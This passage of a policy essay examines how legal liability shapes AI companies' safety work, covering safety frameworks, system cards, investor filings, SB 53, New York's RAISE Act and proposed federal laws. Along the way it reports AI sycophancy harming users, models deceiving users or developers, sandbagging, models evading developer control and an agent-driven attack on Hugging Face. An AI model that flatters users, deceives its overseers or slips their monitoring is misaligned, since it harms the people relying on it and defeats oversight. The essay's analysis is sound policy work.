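In the last row, the company still expects to avoid paying for 96% of the harm from sycophancy, but total harm has fallen by more than a third. A few successful lawsuits could therefore prevent a lot of harm even if most victims never sue.

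If the company expected to pay for 1% of both harms, it would divide the 10 units perfectly, because the split depends only on the ratio between the two shares. But it would have little reason to set aside 10 units. Suppose the company can choose its own budget, and a unit of effort costs as much as a unit of harm. With shares of 64% and 1%, it would spend 8 units in total, while society would want it to spend 28.

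The law is only one influence on q. Bad publicity can drive customers away, employees may resign, and executives may not want to hurt people. But a company might lose business by fixing sycophancy, since Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the flattering model.

The model also treats flattery and a chatbot's false claims about its own work as separate problems. But training a chatbot to be honest might reduce both, so a company worried about one could partly fix the other by accident.

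AI companies don't publish their safety budgets by failure mode, so the available evidence is indirect. It consists of what companies promise to test, what they report having tested, what they tell investors, and when they change their products.

### What the safety frameworks cover

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have similar policies. The entries below for Meta and xAI are from the 2025 versions of their policies.

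| Risk | Frameworks that cover it |
| --- | --- |
| Biological or chemical weapons | All five |
| Hacking | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI; Anthropic tests for it without a formal threshold |
| AI that speeds up AI research | OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Model deception | Google DeepMind, through a threshold for stealth; xAI, through a limit on lying; Anthropic, as part of its work on sabotage |
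| Manipulation or persuasion | Google DeepMind, provisionally; OpenAI until April 2025 |
| Sycophancy | No company has a threshold for it |
| Child safety | Companies handle it under other policies |

Some of the risks these companies focus on, such as making weapons and breaking into computers, are also serious crimes, but OpenAI chose its categories mainly by severity. A risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Every framework includes biological weapons, but a company that cared only about severity would test for them too, so their inclusion doesn't show whether companies are following criminal law or severity.

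Three of the five companies track AI self-improvement because they think it could make every other danger arrive faster. It isn't a crime for an AI system to speed up AI research, and it would be hard to find anyone who could sue over it. This counts against the idea that companies track only the risks they expect to be sued over.

Like the law, however, OpenAI's criteria are poorly suited to harm that builds up slowly. A sycophantic chatbot that makes millions of people slightly too sure of themselves causes no instantaneous harm, and the company can always retrain it. Sycophancy would therefore fall outside the framework even if the total harm were enormous.

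### Persuasion at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its first framework, published as a beta in December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy, and graded each risk from low to critical. A model would reach the critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest, according to the definition quoted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* by the blogger thezvi.

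OpenAI had promised not to release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2025 it rated GPT-4.5 as medium for persuasion, and a rating one step higher would have blocked the model's release.

Two months later OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* replaces it with rules on how OpenAI's models should behave, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The company also left persuasion off its list of less urgent "research categories", which included sandbagging and models that undermine their own safeguards.

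Fortune reports that some experts praised the clearer risk categories in OpenAI's new framework, while others, including former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, had concerns. The writer thezvi complained that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risks, though he added that other companies do some of the same things.

OpenAI's removal of its rule on persuasion fits the theory, because a company that persuades people honestly has little to fear from the law. The rule might also soon have delayed a product, which would be a motive to remove it under any legal system. OpenAI could fairly say that persuasion is hard to measure and that usage rules are a better way to deal with propagandists. But a ban on campaigning applies to OpenAI's customers and doesn't address the possibility that OpenAI itself might tilt ChatGPT's answers.

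Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction. Its safety framework first covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research (Google DeepMind, 2024). In February 2025, it added deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims (Google DeepMind, 2025). In September, it added a threshold for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). The threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

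The company has since done experiments on this. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a method in which researchers record people's attitudes, then randomly assign them to one of three groups. One group gets information without an AI, another talks to a model with no explicit instruction to steer them, and the third talks to a model explicitly instructed to steer them. The researchers then measure changes in what people believe and do. They look at both how often the model uses manipulation and how effective it is.

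Manipulation still ranks below the other dangers. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) calls its manipulation threshold "exploratory" and warns that it may change substantially. The company added a lower threshold for significant but not severe harm from weapons and misalignment, but not from manipulation. It recommends the same protection against theft for a highly manipulative model as for one that helps with weapons, but rejects anything more burdensome because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can defend itself.

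Google DeepMind also classes manipulation as misuse, meaning a hostile person exploiting the model. A chatbot that flatters users because of how the company trained it would not fit that definition.

The framework leaves Google DeepMind much discretion. For instance, the company will consider whether rival models are equally capable and less well protected, since releasing one more would then add little risk. That is logical, but if every company reasoned this way, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. The frontierrisk newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but criticizes its reliance on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

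Within six months, OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google added something very similar, although both operate under the same laws. The EU's code of practice, which covers harmful manipulation and appeared two months earlier, may explain part of Google's decision. But OpenAI signed the code too, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still has only the three tracked categories. OpenAI may assess manipulation separately for European regulators. Even so, the law seems to have mattered less here than what each company's staff believed.

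In its 2024 policy, Anthropic recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but left them out of its commitments because it thought the capability wasn't well enough understood.

### What system cards test

Companies also publish a system card with each major model, which describes the tests they ran before release. These cover far more than the frameworks do. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, gives a rough idea of the priorities:

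| Subject | Approximate length |
| --- | --- |
| Whether people can monitor the model's reasoning | 28 pages |
| Alignment, including deception and obeying restrictions | 23 pages |
| Of which: deceiving users | 2 pages |
| Safe answers for users under 18 | 2 pages |
| Mental health conversations with simulated users | Less than a page |

Page counts don't fit the theory well. OpenAI devoted most space to alignment and to whether humans can follow what a model is thinking, and hardly any law concerned either when it began this research. Page counts are a crude measure, though, since a short section can summarise a lot of work.

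OpenAI tests specifically for model deception. In one test, it gives the model a broken search tool, presumably to see whether the model reports that the search failed or makes up a result. Courts have mostly ignored this problem too.

No heading before the card's preparedness chapter mentions sycophancy, manipulation or persuasion. The GPT-5 card had a section on sycophancy in August 2025, before anyone sued OpenAI over it. OpenAI may now test for sycophancy under another heading, such as mental health. It might also be reluctant to publish a number that a plaintiff's lawyer could quote. If so, lawsuits could lead a company to work harder on a problem while publishing less about it.

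Some of the other tests do correspond to legal risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, one week before eight states sued, lists tests for under-18s and a mental health benchmark that the September card's headings didn't include. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* advertises more consistent limits for under-18s and safer responses when an agent is asked to help with fraud or a violent attack. The policy agenda that OpenAI (2026) published in June has two headings under safety, frontier models and young people, and an adult like Allan Brooks doesn't fit neatly under either.

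Meta's model card for Llama 4, released in April 2025, best fits the theory. It singles out three critical risks: weapons, child safety and cyberattacks. Each involves serious crimes that existed before AI.

Anthropic's cards go further from the law and have included tests of flattery, deception, political even-handedness and child safety. xAI has also tested for sycophancy, but it released Grok 4.1 even though the model gave sycophantic answers in around 20% of cases, up from 7% for Grok 4. xAI's framework does set a limit for deception, allowing a model to lie in up to half the cases on the MASK benchmark. Grok 4.1 scored just under that limit.

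Published research is another possible measure of safety effort. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five large AI companies and six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear once people use a model, such as bias. The researchers also found gaps in work on persuasive and addictive features, as the theory would predict.

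"Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research", a 2025 study of papers from AI companies and universities, reports gaps in research on healthcare, finance and copyright. We wouldn't expect these gaps if companies' safety work followed their legal risk, since they face more lawsuits over copyright than over almost anything else. But a company being sued over copyright has good reason not to publish research on it, so a count of papers can't show how much work it does privately.

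### What companies tell investors

American securities law requires public companies to disclose material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. A company can face a lawsuit if it misleads investors about them. These disclosures are therefore a fairly good record of which harms a company expects to pay for.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares these filings with AI incidents. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies, and had Claude Opus 5.5 sort both into 24 types of risk. On a sample of 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with a person's. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from before and after the incident by a company involved. They counted an incident as disclosed if the company's next filing mentioned that type of risk, even in general terms, or if the company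 reported the incident itself.

Companies disclosed half of these incidents. They disclosed 67% of system failures, such as errors, unreliable performance and security flaws, but only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, meaning damage to public information, democracy or the distribution of power. Persuasion at scale belongs to that group. Disclosure has improved for some harms but hardly at all for others:

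| Kind of harm | Never disclosed, earlier incidents | Never disclosed, recent incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System failures | 61% (2016–19) | 19% (2024–26) |
| Discrimination and toxic content that demean social groups | 85% (before 2024) | 3% (since 2024) |
| Social system harms | 99% (before 2024) | 96% (since 2024) |

Allmendinger and colleagues think the difference depends on whether anyone can make the company pay. Someone whose privacy a company violates can complain to a regulator or claim damages, but nobody in particular owns the public's supply of accurate information. The pattern also holds within single companies. Alphabet's filings covered 66% of its system failures before they happened, but none of its social system harms.

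Chance could produce some of this, because a company that mentions many risks will match many incidents. To check, the researchers shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents from the same year. After shuffling, existing filings covered an average of 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms, compared with the actual 62% and 1%. So companies anticipated system failures only slightly better than chance, but chance is very unlikely to explain why their filings covered so few social harms.

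The study has no separate category for sycophancy. The closest is overreliance and unsafe use, where companies failed to disclose more than half of incidents. Tesla warns investors about accidents involving its driver-assistance systems, while Alphabet, Meta and Snap say little about similar risks from their chatbots. This difference also fits the theory, since courts have heard car crash cases for a century.

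Fraud fits this pattern less well. Its laws are among the clearest, but companies never disclosed 42% of the incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation. In most of these, someone else misused the company's system, and Section 230 often protects the platform. Prosecutors can easily charge the fraudster, but this gives the company little reason to expect a penalty itself. A clear criminal law can therefore leave q low for the developer, a possibility not included in the invented example above.

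Company size also matters. Amazon's filings covered the relevant risk in advance for only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple's did so for 12 of 72. An incident that would ruin a small firm may be too minor to matter to Amazon's or Apple's shareholders.

The study has two large gaps as evidence of safety effort. It leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. It also measures disclosure rather than effort, and a company could warn investors about a danger for years without fixing it, or fix one without telling them. Many disclosures are boilerplate, and after an incident companies rewrote them to mention specifics in only 1% of cases.

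For nearly two-thirds of the system-safety incidents whose type of risk companies had disclosed, the relevant passages mentioned only harm to the company. Investors need to know about that harm, and it is also very close to what companies care about under the model's assumptions.

### Product changes and legal events

Companies have often changed their products soon after a lawsuit or a legal threat.

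| Date | Legal event | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character Technologies | The company announces new safety features the same day |
| August–September 2025 | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI | OpenAI announces parental controls a week later and launches them within five weeks |
| September–October 2025 | The FTC demands information from seven makers of companion chatbots | Character Technologies says it will stop minors from having open-ended chats |
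| August 2026 | Meta settles over teenagers and social media | OpenAI introduces a version of ChatGPT for teenagers |
| October 2026 | Eight states sue OpenAI | OpenAI announces new protections for teenagers 16 days later |

Meta's settlement was the most expensive of these events. According to AsiaOne, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and to add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. The deal ended a trial over social media addiction among teenagers and settled claims by nearly every state. Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so the settlement cost roughly a month of sales, which is enough to make an executive at another company reconsider what a similar case might cost.

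The required measures applied only to Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. A company that has to pay for safety has an interest in making its rivals pay too. OpenAI may have the same motive for requesting policies that cover the whole AI industry, though such policies could also be good.

The settlement probably didn't cause OpenAI to build a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, because both came in August and such a product takes months to develop. The earlier lawsuits, Meta's approaching trial, newspaper stories, worried parents or a sincere wish to protect children could have influenced the decision, and all of these were present at the same time.

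Most of the dates in the table have this problem. A boy's death led to the Raine lawsuit, but it also produced terrible publicity, and OpenAI might have introduced parental controls even if his parents had never sued. A company may also finish a feature early and announce it when it most needs good news. On 30 October, OpenAI's *Safety* page listed "new protections for teens", but two weeks is very little time to design, build and test any. A company can also make a change because it expects a lawsuit, so the change comes before the suit is filed.

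The Hugging Face attack is a good example. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a two-week pause in one type of training for the company's latest models. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of that type on hold and extended its monitoring, which had not covered every training run in which a model used tools. The new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, one of the few published figures for the resources a company devotes to a particular safety problem.

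OpenAI made these changes six weeks before the first lawsuit over the attack and three months before California sued, so they can't have been a response to either, though its lawyers surely knew that someone might sue. The company had another reason to act. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the "critical" level for hacking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later confirmed that it had, meaning the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under its own framework, OpenAI then needed stronger safeguards before release.

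The influence of law is easier to see when a company treats the same harm differently in different places. In January 2026, after users had made Grok undress people in photographs, X announced that it would block users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where such pictures were illegal. A woman in one of these pictures suffers the same humiliation wherever the user lives, but the restriction depended on local law. On this point, X's effort followed the legal category almost exactly.

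The evidence that legal pressure shapes companies' safety work is not as clear for sycophancy. Companies have done much more to protect teenagers than adults, and most of the new laws and many of the lawsuits concern teenagers. But journalists, politicians and the companies' own staff also tend to care more about children, so the difference could exist without any legal pressure.

A change that a company makes after a lawsuit may also achieve less than the company promised. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The group told OpenAI to limit the chatbot to adults until the company could offer teenagers something safe. Laura Zimmerman, the group's director of youth AI research, also questioned whether OpenAI knows which users are teenagers, AsiaOne reports.

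A company that mainly wants to reduce what it might have to pay has reason to prefer visible protections, because it can show a judge a page of parental controls much more easily than a small reduction in flattery. In the model, safety effort always reduces harm, but in practice some of it reduces only the chance of losing in court.

### Work that began before any law required it

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The EU's duties on systemic risk began only in August 2025, and California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework, took effect in 2026.

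Catastrophic risks dominate every framework, even though a purely financial theory predicts that companies will put too little effort into preventing catastrophes. A company can't pay out more than it owns. If an AI-assisted epidemic did $10 trillion of damage and the developer was worth $500 billion, q could be no higher than 5% even if a court held the developer fully responsible. The simplest explanation for the frameworks' focus seems to be that some founders and many researchers joined these companies because they were worried about such risks. Companies may also have hoped that voluntary policies would persuade governments not to impose stricter ones. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks under political pressure, though they had no legal duty to do so.

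Research on sycophancy also started early. Anthropic's researchers published measurements of it in December 2022, almost two years before Garcia's lawsuit, and studied its causes in 2023. Fear of liability doesn't easily explain this research, since the findings could embarrass chatbot makers, including Anthropic.

However, research costs a company less than delaying a product. In February 2025 OpenAI published rules telling its models not to be sycophantic. Two months later it released the flattering GPT-4o update anyway. OpenAI had already identified sycophancy as a problem but had not yet spent enough on preventing it.

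Ridicule from users led OpenAI to withdraw its sycophantic update within days, faster than any court could have forced it to. The company released GPT-5, which was less sycophantic, almost three weeks before the Raines sued.

Public ridicule raises q just as a lawsuit does, as a defender of the theory can point out. But if q includes publicity, conscience and politics as well as law, the theory can explain almost any decision a company makes. We can test only a narrower version, which predicts that companies neglect harms that carry no legal risk. OpenAI's early work on sycophancy and the attention three companies give to AI self-improvement contradict that version, while X's restrictions on Grok support it.

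## Whether enforcement should follow severity

There is a strong case for keeping the existing crime categories, even though AI companies sometimes neglect harms that carry no legal risk, which seems a good reason to tie enforcement to severity. Lawyers worked out much of the case for existing categories in the 1990s while arguing about the internet.

### The law of the horse

In his 1996 lecture *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse*, the federal appeals judge Frank Easterbrook told a conference of internet lawyers that their field was not a distinct subject. The title comes from a former dean who was proud that the University of Chicago's law school offered no course on "The Law of the Horse". People sue over lame horses, kicks and prize money, but lawyers handle these cases with the general law of contract and injury, and would learn little from studying them together. Easterbrook thought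 the same was true of cases about computers. He also warned that lawyers' predictions about new technology tend to be wrong, so the rules they write for it will often be wrong too.

Some of those rules have become outdated, while the general law of fraud has needed far less revision. In 1986, when few people left email on a server for more than 180 days, Congress let American investigators obtain emails older than that without a warrant. Within 20 years, millions of people were keeping much of their private information on servers.

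People can also find out in advance what existing categories prohibit. A company can read more than a century of court rulings on false advertising before it writes an advertisement, but it can't look up how severe the harm from its chatbot's flattery will be, because that depends on how many people use the chatbot and what they do afterwards. If punishment followed severity alone, it would depend partly on luck, since two companies could release equally flattering chatbots and only one might have a user who acts on the flattery and dies.

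Crime categories also restrain officials. An official with a general power to punish severe harm could use it against any chatbot whose opinions the government disliked, whereas a prosecutor who alleges fraud has to show a judge that the defendant lied.

American regulators took a similar position in April 2023, when four agencies issued a joint statement on automated systems. Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Under this position, a fraudster cannot escape liability by blaming the software.

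The law professor Lawrence Lessig answered Easterbrook in *The Law of the Horse* (1999). Lessig argued that people could learn something general from studying the internet, namely how much the design of a system controls what people do. A shopkeeper can see that a boy is too young to buy pornography, but website operators in the 1990s couldn't. The same law therefore worked in the shop and failed online, even if its wording covered both. Legislators could respond by regulating the software, for example by requiring browsers to signal that the user is a child.

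Lessig's reply applies well to chatbots, because a company can change how its chatbot speaks to users with a single update, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in April 2025. Easterbrook's argument is convincing for a case like Sanchez's, where a person used a new tool to commit an old wrong. It is much less convincing for Allan Brooks's case, because the design choice that harmed him affected every user.

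### When old law doesn't fit

Britain had no specific law against hacking in the mid-1980s, when Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen got into Prestel, British Telecom's early online service, and reached Prince Philip's mailbox. Prosecutors charged them with forgery, arguing that entering someone else's password created a false document. The Court of Appeal overturned the convictions and called the prosecution a "Procrustean attempt" to fit the facts into a law not designed for them. The House of Lords agreed in 1988, and Parliament passed the Computer Misuse Act two years later.

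Computer intrusion is now an established crime and one of the clearest legal grounds for acting against harm by AI agents, but it began as the kind of technology-specific law that Easterbrook distrusted. A defender of Easterbrook could reply that Parliament did well to wait until it understood the problem. Waiting did fairly little harm in 1988, when few people had anything online to steal. It does more harm when a company can release a harmful product to hundreds of millions of people in a day.

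A badly fitting law can also produce the wrong remedy. Steve Kramer, who arranged the fake Biden calls, owes $6 million for disguising a phone number. If California wins its deception claim against OpenAI, the company could avoid future claims of that kind by promising less about safety, without making its agents any safer. That may be why the state's lawyers also pleaded public nuisance and asked for changes to how OpenAI works.

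### California and New York

The California Legislature tried to tie duties to severity in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

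The framework has to address "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
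- It acts without meaningful human supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

So even a law about severity relies partly on existing crimes. California's legislators used them cleverly. The definition covers conduct by a model that would be a crime if a human did it, so nobody has to prove that anyone at the company had criminal intent. Evading control is the only item on the list with no counterpart in older criminal law.

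SB 53 is weaker on penalties. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. A California Legislature analysis shows that late amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. The office of the bill's state senate sponsor said the law creates no new liability for harms caused by AI.

The attack on Hugging Face shows how high the threshold is. Nobody died, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion. The attack would probably count as a critical safety incident only under the rule on models that deceive their developers, and a lawyer could dispute whether it met each of that rule's conditions.

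California's allegations about missing monitoring better fit a different part of SB 53, which penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework. But the caption of the state's complaint cites only the two older laws, which allow a broader order and possibly much larger penalties. The state doesn't seem to have announced any penalty under SB 53.

The law improves on ordinary consumer protection in one respect, because a large developer can no longer avoid a deception claim by publishing nothing about safety. However, a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to keep it vague.

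New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. It is stricter in requiring developers to describe their safety practices "in detail" and to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The original bill set these at $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The act rules out private lawsuits over violations.

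New York also creates an office to run the scheme and makes large developers pay its costs. This addresses the risk that an attorney general with a fixed budget may ignore even a harm that the law clearly covers, which no definition can prevent. The act has no enforcement record yet because it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Legislature's published code.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this modest approach. Governments that regulate early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious danger. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which also covers a similar law in Illinois, agrees that transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good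 argument for a first law, but companies will produce evidence only about the risks that legislators ask about, and neither California's law nor New York's requires evidence about flattery.

### Three proposals in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three stronger proposals from members of Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

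| Law or proposal | Trigger | Main duties | Penalty or power | Enforcement so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, California | Very large models; catastrophic risk | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | None announced, it seems |
| RAISE Act, New York | Nearly the same as California | The same, with faster reporting | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Starts in January 2027 |
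| FRONTIER Act | Advanced models | Independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government can block a model | Not law |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Get approval first, with independent evaluation | No release without approval | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Internal or external deployment of a frontier model | Accept government evaluators and meet safety standards | Civil penalties, blocked releases and liability to third parties | Not law; most measures would start after 18 months |

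The SAFE AI Act is the only one that would let the government limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. It also has the only Republican backer, Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

An earlier and quite different proposal in Congress, the June draft of the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws on frontier model development for three years but left general consumer-protection and product-liability law alone, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. States would have lost much of their new law on catastrophic risk while keeping their older law on deception. The first FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft in July. Its sponsors wanted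 uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports.

Anthropic, too, has drafted a bill. It would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, credits the company with proposing a test that a court can enforce. Neely adds that such a threshold doesn't imply that smaller harms are acceptable, but asks whether a company that would have to meet the test should write it.

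### Harm that stays below the threshold

Ruth, the baker, lost $90,000 after a chatbot praised her plan for a second shop. If the same chatbot led 12,000 owners to lose as much, their losses would total $1.08 billion, above the $1 billion threshold in California's and New York's laws. Neither law would apply, because the losses would come from thousands of conversations rather than a single incident, and the chatbot wouldn't have built a weapon, done anything that would be a crime if a person did it, or escaped anyone's control. For the same reasons, 60 suicides after 60 separate conversations would probably fall outside both laws.

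| Failure mode | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The three federal proposals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Not covered | Unlikely, unless evaluators choose to test for it |
| Manipulation | Only if it leads to something like theft or extortion on a catastrophic scale | Possible under broad safety standards |
| Model deception | Reportable if it targets the developer and materially increases catastrophic risk; deceiving users mostly isn't covered | Likely for deception of developers and evaluators |
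| Persuasion at scale | Not covered | Unlikely, and it would raise free-speech objections |

The federal column is partly guesswork, since much would depend on standards that nobody has written yet. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act is easier to assess. It would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which fits the attack on Hugging Face well. A separate proposal from Representative Lori Trahan, the CLAIM Act, would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Both proposals could leave out most victims of sycophancy and manipulation because those victims, like Brooks and Ruth, are users rather than third parties.

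A high threshold makes sense for a power as drastic as blocking a model, but less sense for a duty to test. A legislature could instead base that duty on how many people use a product, as the EU does by placing extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there. If a chatbot has 100 million users and its bad advice costs them an average of $10 each a year, it does $1 billion of harm annually without causing any incident that people would report. A trigger based on reach would cover the chatbot before anyone had measured that loss.

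### A general duty of care

A duty of care would require AI companies to take reasonable steps to protect people from harm, whatever form the harm takes. Authorities would no longer need a law that describes sycophancy or manipulation. Britain has had a duty like this for workplaces since 1974. Employers must protect the public from risks created by their work, as far as is reasonably practicable, and breaking the duty is a crime. After London's Science Museum failed to maintain its cooling towers properly, a court held in 1993 that prosecutors had to prove only that the public was exposed to a risk of legionnaires' disease, not that anyone had caught it.

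A similar duty for chatbots would remove two of the hardest steps in Ruth's case, which are finding a law that applies and proving what caused her loss. An authority could act on evidence that the model flattered people dangerously often. But the duty might not bring Ruth any compensation.

The main objection is that the duty would be vague. People broadly agree on what a clean cooling tower looks like, but not on how much a chatbot should encourage someone who wants to open a shop. A cautious company might make its chatbot refuse to discuss business plans, which would hurt people who get good advice from it. An American court would also ask whether the state was punishing speech, particularly if the duty covered political or religious conversations. These objections are weaker if the duty is limited to physical and psychiatric injury, or to children, as Vermont's partly is, but a narrower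 duty would again exclude Ruth.

### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that the defendant was careless. American courts apply it to defective products and to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, and a court might one day extend it to testing AI agents that can hack.

The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 why the liability rule can also change how much of an activity a company does. Suppose an agent service earns its developer $30 million a year but, even with every reasonable precaution, does $50 million of harm to outsiders. Under negligence law the developer owes nothing because it was careful, so it keeps the service running. Under strict liability it would have to pay for the harm, lose $20 million a year, and close the service.

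Whether the service should close depends on how much its customers benefit. If they gain $40 million beyond what they pay, the total benefit is $70 million, which outweighs the harm. Strict liability would close the service anyway, because the developer pays for all of the harm but collects only part of the benefit. The risk of over-caution is therefore greatest for products that are widely useful and cheap, as most chatbots are. If the harm comes from what a chatbot says, strict liability could also discourage developers from letting it give useful but risky information.

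Strict liability still requires proof of an injury and its cause. Ruth would have to show that the chatbot, and not the rent, ruined her second shop. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have partly addressed this problem by letting courts presume the causal link in some cases and order companies to disclose evidence, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for liability rules after this year's incidents with AI agents, including rules on who is responsible for harm during testing.

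### Compulsory incident reporting

Reporting helps at the start, when nobody outside the company knows about an incident. It restricts free speech relatively little, since the company only has to state facts. A well-drafted list of reportable incidents can also be specific enough to avoid vagueness.

It is hard to get people to report honestly when an authority might use the report against them. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. To encourage reporting, the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. A similar arrangement for AI would bring in more information about near misses, but authorities would have to give up some enforcement cases. SB 53 compromises by exempting incident reports from public records law, which makes them hard for victims to get,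 while still allowing the attorney general to sue.

Incident reports also suit sudden harms much better than gradual ones. If a chatbot gradually makes a million people overconfident, there is no single incident to report. For sycophancy, regulators would do better to require regular measurements of the kind researchers already make, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer or sides with a user who is plainly in the wrong.

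### Audits

An audit would help with proof, because an auditor could test the model directly or, with privacy safeguards, read the other users' conversations that Ruth can't get. An early version of SB 53 required independent audits (Stanford Law School, *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis*, 2025), but legislators dropped the requirement. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California now has to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find out whether a company follows its framework.

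AI developers may face safety audits even without a statute. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who wants to be hired again may be lenient with the client. Arthur Andersen, for example, approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. The SAFE AI Act would avoid this problem by using government evaluators, but the government would have to recruit people whom AI companies can pay far more.

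Auditors also need a standard to check against, and an audit of compliance with a company's framework won't detect sycophancy if the framework doesn't mention it. A legislature could require auditors to test for all four failure modes and publish the results, without setting a pass mark. Officials would still have some influence over speech, especially in tests of political persuasion, where someone has to decide what counts as a balanced answer. But the company wouldn't be fined for an answer judged unbalanced.

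The main reason to treat testing differently from punishment is that a vague rule does far less damage when the worst result is that a company has to measure something and publish an embarrassing number than when someone can go to prison. Governments could therefore base testing and reporting requirements on severity, counting small harms to very many people, and still punish only clearly defined wrongs. Testing would also give legislators better evidence about which new wrongs to define, so they might not have to wait for a prosecution to fail, as the one against Gold and Schifreen did.
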